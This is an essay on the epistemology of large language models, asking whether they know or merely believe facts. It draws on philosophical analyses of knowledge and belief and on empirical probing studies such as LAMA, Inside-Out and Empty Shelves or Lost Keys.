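# Do language models know things, or merely believe them?

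## What does knowing require, and how does a language model produce an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns it picked up from a very large body of earlier text. When asked for the capital of Australia, it will correctly answer "Canberra". Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, gives some reason to doubt that the model knows this, although most people would readily say it does. A road sign can display a true sentence and a quiz contestant can guess one, so knowing that Canberra is the capital requires more than producing a true sentence.

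The question is about knowledge of facts, which philosophers call knowledge-that or propositional knowledge. This is different from knowing a person, and perhaps also from knowledge-how, such as knowing how to swim.

### Truth, belief and justification

Most discussions start from a definition with three parts. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows a proposition if, and only if, three conditions hold together:

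1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person has justification for that belief.

The first condition excludes error, so someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know it. The second excludes facts that a person has met but does not accept, as when a traveller reads "Canberra" in a guidebook and takes it for a misprint. (Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely.) The third excludes lucky guesses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player, Dylan, who likes jacks and for no better reason believes that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he had one chance in 32, and nobody would say he knew.

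Philosophers call the definition of knowledge as justified true belief the traditional analysis, though the tradition is shorter than the name suggests. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that before the Second World War their authors rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the time held that knowing and believing are different attitudes, so that a person who knows something does not also believe it. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, instead traces the definition to Plato and reports that philosophers generally accepted it for over two thousand years, but Verhaegh has much the better evidence. This history matters here because the belief condition, a fairly recent part of the definition, causes the most trouble when the candidate knower is a machine.

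People also use "know" more loosely. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right answer may be the number who say "Vienna", however they arrived at it. Some philosophers think this is a genuine weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, while others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider it loose talk. Much everyday talk about what language models know probably uses the word this way. Philosophers argue about the stronger sense, and in that sense it is hard to say whether the model knows anything about Canberra.

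In that stronger sense, "know" is a factive verb, which means a speaker can truly apply it only when the thing known is true. People can believe things that are false. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher whose work Verhaegh discusses, gave the example of a planned walk in a gorge. One walker says he knows there will be water in it, because he saw plenty flowing there that morning. If the walkers find water, they will agree that he knew, but if the gorge is dry, they will say he only believed it, even though his evidence was the same either way. Allan Hazlett has argued that "know" is not factive, because people say things like "everyone knew Clinton would win" about the 2016 American election. Most epistemologists interpret such statements as exaggeration.

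Knowledge is factive, meaning that only what is true can be known. Examining every number inside a model would therefore not be enough to establish that it knows what the capital of Australia is. An engineer would also have to check which city is the capital.

### The stopped clock

A case that Bertrand Russell published in 1948 suggests that the three conditions are not sufficient. In the version in *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Hetherington, 2018), someone glances at a wall clock and comes to believe that it is 9:12. It is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The person has relied on clocks for years and has no reason to doubt this one, so the belief seems well supported as well as true. Yet it does not seem to be knowledge. A glance a few minutes later would have produced the same belief, and it would have been false.

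Such cases are now named after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* presented two of his own. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. He had good evidence for his conclusion, but it is true for reasons unrelated to that evidence.

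Philosophers added the justification condition to the definition of knowledge to rule out luck, but these cases show that it rules out only lucky guesses. Because good evidence can mislead, a belief can rest on good evidence and still be true only by coincidence. One could require evidence that guarantees the truth of what it supports, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any of our evidence about the world does that, so hardly anyone would know anything about the world. Most philosophers have preferred to keep justification fallible and look for a further condition that ties the belief to the fact, but no proposal has won general agreement. A language model's answer might also be true only by coincidence, as in the case of the stopped clock.

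The clock also illustrates a second disagreement, about where justification comes from. Suppose two walkers see, remember and think exactly the same things, but one passes a working clock and the other passes the stopped one. According to internalism, justification depends on reasons or states the thinker can access, so the two walkers are equally justified. Some internalists say instead that it depends on the thinker's mental states, whether or not the thinker can reach them by reflection, and on that version too the walkers are equally justified. Externalism is the view that what makes a belief justified or known may lie outside the thinker's awareness. An externalist can therefore say that the walkers differ, because only one of them is reading a clock that tracks the time. The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified when the process that formed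 it mostly yields true beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* separates the dispute about justification from a parallel one about knowledge. A philosopher may hold that justification depends entirely on the thinker's own perspective and also that knowledge does not require justification. These positions call for different evidence about a language model. A reliabilist would examine how the model came to give its answers and how often they are right. An internalist would ask whether anything that supports the answer is available to the model, and whether it makes sense to call anything available to a model.

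### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units carries a number called a weight. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

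Nothing in a trained model's weights looks like a list of capital cities. A model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, but it also writes sentences that don't appear in that text, so it is not a table of stored replies.

When a user types a question, the model runs the same computation on the user's words. For each position *i* it computes

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁),

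the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.05, with the rest spread over other words. The program could always take the most probable token, but it often samples instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing less probable tokens. If the program samples from these probabilities unaltered, the same model with the same weights will produce "Sydney" about one time in twenty, so a single answer is weak evidence about the model. The figure 0.93 is the probability that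 "Canberra" comes next in a text of this sort, and interpreting it as a degree of confidence that Canberra is the capital requires a further argument.

Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the network further, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. This changes what the weights are selected for, because human raters can mark an answer down for being wrong, while pretraining rewards predicting whatever people are likely to have written, true or false.

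*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a deflationary view that takes the simplicity of the training task as a reason to think that the models understand nothing and rely on superficial features of text. Millière and Buckner reply that people who argue this way confuse the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Their reply seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against the claim that models know things and doesn't show that they do.

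Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model generates these tokens like any others, and they become part of the input for everything that follows. If a model first writes that the largest city in Australia is not the capital, it will normally be less likely to then name Sydney as the capital. But the written reasoning may not accurately describe the computation that led to the answer.

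As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network calculates numbers called activations. These change with every token, while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can record the activations and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some piece of information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers alter the activations and observe the output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

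Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that asking this already treats a mere model as an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein dispute the claim that language models merely parrot text and do not represent the world, but Millière and Buckner report that the pair remain doubtful about full-blown belief, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if a model literally answers questions, we should also credit it with the beliefs that answering presupposes. In a seminar exchange recounted by Jessica (2026) in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a listener objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker protests that human belief is no clear standard either. The dispute matters for any definition of knowledge that includes belief.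 On such a definition, models without beliefs know nothing, however accurate their answers are. If models do have beliefs, whether they know anything still depends on justification and luck. A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, and on their view a model without beliefs might still know where the Australian parliament sits.

### The model's knowledge and the user's

Whether a language model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a separate question from whether a person who asks the model comes to know it. The philosopher David Armstrong, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) mentions among the forerunners of reliabilism, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Although Armstrong used the comparison for a different purpose, it also helps here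 because someone who reads a good thermometer can come to know that the room is at 21 degrees. The thermometer believes nothing, and we don't have to credit it with knowledge to explain how the reader knows the temperature. People could gain knowledge from a language model in the same way.

Conversely, even if the model knows the answer, its user may not. A user who distrusts chatbots and dismisses the answer does not believe it, and so, on the traditional analysis, does not know it. Another user may believe everything the model writes with no idea whether it is reliable. An internalist will say that this user has no justification, whatever is true of the model.

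A user who accepts a model's answer clearly has a belief. The open questions are whether the user has good enough grounds for trusting the model on this kind of question, and whether it was more than luck that the answer was right. The same questions apply to the walker in Russell's story, and we can answer them without deciding whether the clock has beliefs. Suppose a test finds that a model answers 95 of 100 geography questions correctly. That result gives a user a direct reason to trust the model's next answer about a capital city. Concluding that the model itself knows geography requires further premises about what belief is and what justifies it.

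## How do researchers define and measure knowledge in language models?

Much of the research on what language models know goes back to a fill-in-the-blank test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the test, which gives models sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts a model as knowing the fact if it predicts the missing word. Many later researchers adopted both the test and this use of "know".

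Most of the facts came from databases that store them as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote one sentence template by hand and left the object blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words by probability. The largest set held 34,039 facts. BERT-large, which had learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, did best on this set, ranking the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. A baseline that ignored the subject and always named the relation's most common object in the test data scored 22.0%. BERT did far better on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as "capital of" (74.5%).

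Petroni and colleagues argued that such scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have drawn out more facts. But the scores may also include correct answers that don't reflect knowledge. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) followed this up by adding a negation to each LAMA sentence or putting a misleading word in front of it, such as "Talk?" before a sentence about birds. According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped steeply under such changes, and it could guess some answers from surface cues, much as a person might guess an Italian birthplace from an Italian name. Further training made models much more robust.

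LAMA checks the truth condition of the traditional analysis by comparing a model's predictions with answers from a database. It treats each prediction as a belief and does not check for justification or luck. A small difference in probability can also decide whether a model counts as knowing a fact. BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, but Rome ranked slightly above Florence, the correct answer, so BERT did not know the fact by LAMA's standard.

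### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues thought that computer scientists were using the word "knowledge" too loosely. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), they took five definitions from philosophy, restated them for language models and suggested how to test for each. They say a model "believes" a statement when it has high confidence in it compared with rival statements.

| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Suggested test |
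|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it and all that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it | Ask about the statement, its consequences and possible contradictions |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and there is some rationale for the belief | Find training text that states it, or check the model's written reasoning |
| Knowledge bank | the model includes it in its "knowledge bank" | None; the researchers advise against this definition |
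| Virtue | it is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness drives the belief | Trace the answer to its source and show that the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones |
| Prediction | the model probably has a true belief in it and in its relevant consequences | As for true belief, on a sample of relevant consequences |

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions of knowledge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. According to the model's answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals do not lay eggs. The researchers combined the two answers about eggs into a single belief, "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", and took this to imply that platypuses are not mammals. They concluded that Llama-3 fails the true-belief definition. It met the justified-true-belief definition because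 its step-by-step explanation was correct, and the prediction-based definition because mammals mostly do not lay eggs.

It is doubtful that Llama-3's answers contradict each other. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation that tolerates exceptions, just as "dogs have four legs" allows for a three-legged dog. The answers conflict only if Llama-3 meant that no mammal at all lays eggs, and the researchers did not ask it that. In its step-by-step explanation, the model wrote that monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, are mammals that lay eggs. The paper prints only the start of its "no" answer about mammals, so the rest may have mentioned monotremes too. Llama-3 also listed live birth as a key characteristic of mammals without qualification, which could suggest the stricter meaning, but many biology teachers would do the same.

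Even with a real contradiction, the true-belief definition would be too demanding. Any statement has infinitely many consequences, and people believe few of them. Someone who knows the rules of chess does not have a belief about which side can force a win from every position. The ban on conflicting beliefs is even stricter. In standard logic, an impossible statement implies every statement. If arithmetic errors count as impossible statements, then someone who thinks that 17 × 24 is 418 (it is 408) has a belief that implies that Paris is not the capital of France. Taken literally, the definition means that this person knows nothing. In practice, Fierro and colleagues would test only a sample of consequences. That seems a sensible way to measure how consistent a model's answers are, but a few failures would not show that the model doesn't know the original fact.

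### What 105 researchers said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Larger shares, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, said models could know things in principle.

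I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the respondents were volunteers whom the researchers reached through mailing lists and personal contacts.

The groups were also small. Among the computer scientists, about one more person answered "yes" than "no". The paper appeared in November 2024 and doesn't date the survey, so "now" refers to models from that year or earlier.

The researchers suggest that people disagree about whether models know things because they define knowledge slightly differently. Their figures only partly support this. The virtue definition had the most support among philosophers (62%) and tied for the most among computer scientists (57%). This shared preference cannot explain why one group was three times as likely as the other to say that current models know things. The groups may instead disagree about what the models are like.

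Both groups rejected the knowledge-bank definition, including 84% of the philosophers. The paper attributes this definition to Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of knowledge-first epistemology. On that view, knowledge cannot be analysed into belief plus other conditions, and it helps to explain belief and justification. But the paper describes Williamson as a relativist who thinks truth depends on the agent, and its formal appendix drops the requirement that what is known must be true. Williamson keeps that requirement, and his theory does not involve a store of statements inside a model. The vote is therefore weak evidence about knowledge-first epistemology. The paper also credits Robert Nozick with the justified-true-belief definition and describes Gettier's 1963 article as a challenge to him. Nozick is known for a rival theory, published in 1981, on which a belief must track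 the truth to count as knowledge.

### Ranking the possible answers

A model that narrowly prefers Rome to Florence is in a different state from one that has no idea where Conti was born, and a single answer cannot separate them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by how a model ranks many possible answers. Take a question *q*, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair each correct answer *a* with each wrong answer *b*. Some scoring method S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge, by that method, is

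K = (number of pairs with S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *b*)) / (number of all pairs).

K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

The scoring method can be external, using only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs, or internal, using its activations as well. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method. The researchers' internal method was a probe trained on separate questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One of their examples is the question which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

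| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

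Gemma knows the answer perfectly according to the probe's ranking, but the probe gives "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.080. A perfect ranking shows that the probe scores the right answers higher than the wrong ones, but not that the model's internal state marks any answer as true. Marking an answer as true would be closer to what philosophers mean by outright belief.

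The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model marked them. If the correct answer from the database was not among them, the researchers added it. The probe's K was higher than that of the best external method in every comparison. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts.

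These results show that the activations contain information that the tested output scores miss. The model may not use that information, a limitation that *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes for probes in general. The definition of hidden knowledge also refers to every possible external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Llama's gap is small mainly because asking the model whether an answer was true worked well for it, so a better external method might narrow the gap for other models too.

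Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, press this objection. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Much of what a probe seemed to reveal as hidden knowledge was also available in the model's own scores for "yes" and "no". The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between those two scores did so 89% of the time. The model always answered "yes" because that difference was always positive, and moving the cut-off by one fixed amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking almost vanished.

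Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their result gives strong reason to doubt studies that compare a probe only with a model's bare answers. It casts less doubt on *Inside-Out*, which compares rankings with rankings, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. Their main task also supplied the premises in the prompt, so the model had to reason rather than recall a fact, and they did not test natural questions.

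### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use probes, so it can test commercial models whose activations are not public. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gives the right answer to at least one prompt that includes the article's text leading up to the fact. It *knows* the fact if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly. The questions cover the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. For example, one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and the other is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

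OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered without first writing out reasoning. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Nearly all the models did worse on questions in the reverse direction, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may consist of encoded facts that a model fails to recall but that the right prompt would bring out.

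When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. But Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

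*Inside-Out* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* share several authors but use "know" in conflicting ways. If a model never writes the correct answer but a probe ranks it first, the model has perfect knowledge by the ranking definition and none by the recall definition. Everyday usage is closer to the ranking definition here, since people say that someone with a name on the tip of their tongue knows it. Recall matters more to users, though, because they see only the model's answers, not its activations. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma answers "BMW" about three times in four.

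## Can something know without believing?

A man who has Jane Austen's name on the tip of his tongue knows who wrote *Emma*, as people ordinarily use the word. Most philosophers would add that he believes Austen wrote it, because they hold that nobody can know something without believing it. This claim is the entailment thesis. For any thinker *s* and any proposition *p*,

if *s* knows that *p*, then *s* believes that *p*.

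The thesis that knowledge requires belief can support opposite conclusions about language models. Someone who is sure that models have no beliefs can infer that they know nothing, and someone who is sure that models know things can infer that they have beliefs.

### Why most philosophers accept it

Knowledge seems to require belief, since it sounds odd to say that Ann knows it is raining but doesn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, add that knowing something involves a fit between the mind and the world, and that a person who does not believe a truth has failed to fit her mind to it.

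*Belief through thick and thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2013) gives two further arguments that knowing requires believing. The first is that knowing something is a way of taking it to be true, and therefore a kind of belief. Anyone who thinks of knowledge as an ability to get things right will reject that premise. The second concerns assertion. Suppose a colleague announces that the bridge is closed. A listener can object with "That isn't true", "You don't know that" or "You don't believe that", and each reply challenges the colleague's right to make the announcement. A single rule, that people should assert only what they know, explains all three objections if knowing requires both truth and belief. Otherwise, assertion would need three separate rules.

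The argument from assertion is the better of the two because it starts from how people talk rather than from a view of what knowledge is. It isn't conclusive, though, because someone who says "You don't believe that" may only be accusing the colleague of insincerity.

Some everyday remarks, such as "I don't believe it, I know it", seem to count against the thesis that knowing requires believing. In the early twentieth century, some philosophers, including H. A. Prichard at Oxford, held that knowing something excludes believing it. Rose and Schaffer compare the remark with "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it". The speaker does have some of the money, but saying only "some" would be misleadingly weak.

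### Radford's examinee

Colin Radford published the best-known counterexample to the view that knowing requires believing in 1966. A student named Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, his answers feel to him like guesses, but many are right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Jean is surprised and concludes that he does know some English history. Radford thought that Jean had known the date without believing it. He later gave his reason in a slogan that Rose and Schaffer quote, "He remembers, so he knows." Jean answered correctly because he remembered a date he had once learned, whereas an ordinary guesser has no such memory.

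David Armstrong replied in 1969 that the case is too unclear to test a theory. He thought philosophers should first work out what knowledge and belief are, using more secure evidence, and then see what their theory implies about Jean. He also suggested that Jean might believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not. People who notice Jean's doubt would then wrongly conclude that he lacks the correct belief. Other defenders of the thesis, such as Keith Lehrer, said that Jean does not believe the date and so does not know it.

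Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, point out that unclear cases can also be evidence, so Armstrong's advice to set the case aside is not obviously right. A theory gains support if it correctly predicts that people will find it clear that Jean knows the date but unclear whether he believes it.

### What people say about Kate, a collie and a cash register

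Radford suspected that philosophers rejected his example because they had learned the definition of knowledge from a narrow range of cases. If so, people without that training should be more willing to accept it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this by giving a short questionnaire to passers-by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

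| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate studied for her exam, panics, and writes the correct date of Elizabeth's death as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed but drives towards it, absorbed in music | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, has seen proof that athletes are as capable as her other students, but treats them as if they were not | 63% | 23% |
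| Jamie, scared by a horror film, shouts when a friend turns on the tap, as if aliens might come out | 83% | 30% |
| Tim has ample evidence that his wife is cheating but refuses to admit it | 87% | 67% |
| **All five** | 77% | 41% |

The differences for Ben and Tim were not statistically significant, but the other three were. Some people might avoid "believes" because "knows" is stronger and also applies. To check this, the researchers wrote a version in which Kate puts 1613, which is wrong, so she cannot know it. Only 27% said she believed that date, so this does not seem to explain why so few people said she believed the correct one. A second check was less helpful to the researchers, because 77% said Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, nearly as many as said she knew it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "think" to mean something like "guess". But "believe"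 may have been the misleading word. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, English speakers often use "I believe that" to express a faith-like conviction or to signal that they are unsure.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain their results with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described knowing as a capacity and believing as a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes but tends not to.

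Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, extended the experiments to other kinds of knower, including God, a cash register and a border collie named Cassie. Cassie barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is. Buckwalter and colleagues report that 28% of participants said Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. Another case described Karen, a physics student who still accepts her parents' teaching that the earth is the centre of the universe, but answers "true" in an exam when asked whether the earth revolves around the sun. A larger share of participants, 46%, said Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. Murray and colleagues conclude that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent.

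### How much belief does knowledge need?

Rose and Schaffer defend the entailment thesis by distinguishing two senses of "believe". An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses at the time, while a dispositional belief is information that is available for such endorsement. Knowledge cannot require occurrent belief, because a sleeping adult knows that 7 + 5 = 12, but the sleeper does still believe it dispositionally. Kate has no occurrent belief about the date, but on their view she has a dispositional one that her panic merely blocks, just as a well-packed glass is still fragile even if the packing stops it from breaking when struck.

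When Rose and Schaffer asked each participant both questions about Kate, 18 of 35 said that she knew the date but did not believe it, which strengthened the case against their own view. They then asked whether Kate still believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it. This time only 9 of 46 said that she knew the date without believing it, and 28 said that she did both. That result proves little, because the question defined belief as stored information.

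A subtler version of the experiment avoids this problem. Rose and Schaffer added Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate but was asleep during the exam. Most participants (83%) said Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. When the researchers then asked about Kate, using the plain word "believe", only 10 of 53 said she knew the date without believing it. Kate's story had not changed, so thinking about someone asleep had apparently brought the dispositional sense to mind.

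Karen's case needs a different explanation, since nothing blocks her from recalling what she learned in class. Buckwalter and colleagues say she has a "thin" belief that the earth revolves around the sun but not a "thick" one. A thin belief only represents something as true, while a thick belief adds something to that, such as emotional endorsement, open assent or a readiness to act on it. On their version of the entailment thesis, knowledge requires only thin belief.

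In their repetition of the experiment, 11% of participants said that Karen believes that the earth revolves around the sun. When asked whether she thinks so "at least on some level", 66% said yes, and the share who said that she knows it without believing it fell from 37% to 12%. For Cassie, the same change of wording reduced that share from 16% to 8%. People may agree to almost anything "on some level", so the researchers also added the phrase to the question about Karen's knowledge. Then 80% said that she knows, 81% said that she thinks so, and 8% said that she knows but does not think so. They also made up a lazy student, Sloan, who answers an astronomy exam question at random and happens to get it right. Only 28% said that Sloan thought, on some level, that his answer was right.

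The surveys therefore give little reason to reject the entailment thesis for people, as long as "belief" means something fairly undemanding. Schwitzgebel saw similar common ground in a blog post, *problematizing b condition on knowledge* (2013). He wrote that a fact must register with people in some way for them to know it, but they need not live by it. He thought the nature of this weaker connection was a wide-open question.

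Buckwalter and colleagues describe thin belief both as taking something to be true and as storing it as information. In people the two usually go together, but a phone's address book stores the information that Ann lives at number 9, and it would be strange to say that the phone takes this to be true. If storage is enough for thin belief, GPT-5 has thin beliefs about nearly all the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, and the phone has one about Ann's address. If thin belief requires more, the surveys don't show what else a language model would need. Buckwalter and colleagues left the cash register out of their own experiments because it raises deep questions about which things have minds, but those are the questions that matter most for language models.

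Radford credits Jean with knowledge because Jean's memory produced his answer, and this reason also applies to some models better than to others. Something similar may happen when a model fails to recall a fact directly but retrieves it after writing out some reasoning. But in the case of Gemma and the Volvo bus, nobody has shown that the information the probe picks up guides what the model writes.

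The human cases also give no example of a knower with no beliefs at all. Kate and Karen may each lack one particular belief, but they have many others. A language model that knew things would have no beliefs if the sceptics about its beliefs were right.

### Knowledge as a state of mind

Knowledge-first epistemology may look like a way around this difficulty, since it does not define knowledge in terms of belief. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowing is a mental state in its own right. Some mental states are factive, such as seeing that it is raining or remembering that it rained yesterday. According to Williamson, knowing is the most general factive mental state, so anyone who sees or remembers that something is so also knows it. He explains belief in terms of knowledge: to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, and a belief succeeds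 only if it amounts to knowledge.

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls that he had long distrusted the search for definitions. A philosopher would propose an analysis of knowledge, someone would find a counterexample, and the philosopher would add another clause. His own work on telling things apart gave him a more positive reason to start from knowledge. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. If *l*(*x*) is the length of rod *x*, then two rods *x* and *y* are indiscriminable when, for all one knows,

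*l*(*x*) = *l*(*y*).

It follows that nobody can discriminate two rods of exactly the same length, since nobody can know something false. If we replace knowledge with rational belief in this account, a person who rationally but mistakenly believes that two equal rods differ would count as having discriminated them. Requiring the belief to be true would solve this problem, but Williamson regards such repairs as a sign that the theory starts from the wrong concept.

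Williamson accepts that whoever knows something believes it. He denies only that knowledge can be defined as belief plus other conditions. He compares knowledge to the colour red. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as being coloured plus some further feature that can be specified without mentioning red.

If anything, Williamson's view makes it harder to show that a machine knows something. On the traditional analysis, a researcher could look for a belief-like state inside a model and then check separately whether it is true and well supported. Williamson offers no such checklist. He holds that knowing is a mental state, so only something with a mind can know. A researcher would therefore need reason to think that a model remembers that Canberra is Australia's capital, rather than merely storing data that leads it to write "Canberra".

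Williamson also suggests that people naturally think about knowledge before belief, and some psychologists agree. In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, including Buckwalter and Turri, reviewed research on how humans and other animals understand minds. They argued that non-human primates track what others know but not what they believe, and that children understand knowledge earlier than belief. Adults also decide more quickly whether someone knows something than whether someone believes it.

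Parts of this evidence are disputed. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants were sensitive to another person's false belief, but later attempts to reproduce such findings have had mixed success. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that great apes looked towards where a person would mistakenly search for an object. It is also hard to tell whether an ape is tracking knowledge or something simpler, such as who has seen what.

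Even if Phillips and colleagues are right, their claim is about how observers think of minds, so it does not count against the thesis that knowledge entails belief. Dogs are mammals even though a child can learn to recognise them long before learning what a mammal is.

### From answers to knowledge

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that these descriptions are literally true. They object to settling the question of belief by looking at the low-level details of how models compute, or by first adopting a theory of mind. They reason that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and acting implies intention. They conclude that ChatGPT is a cognitive agent on a par with humans. In words quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*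 (2026), "it can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things".

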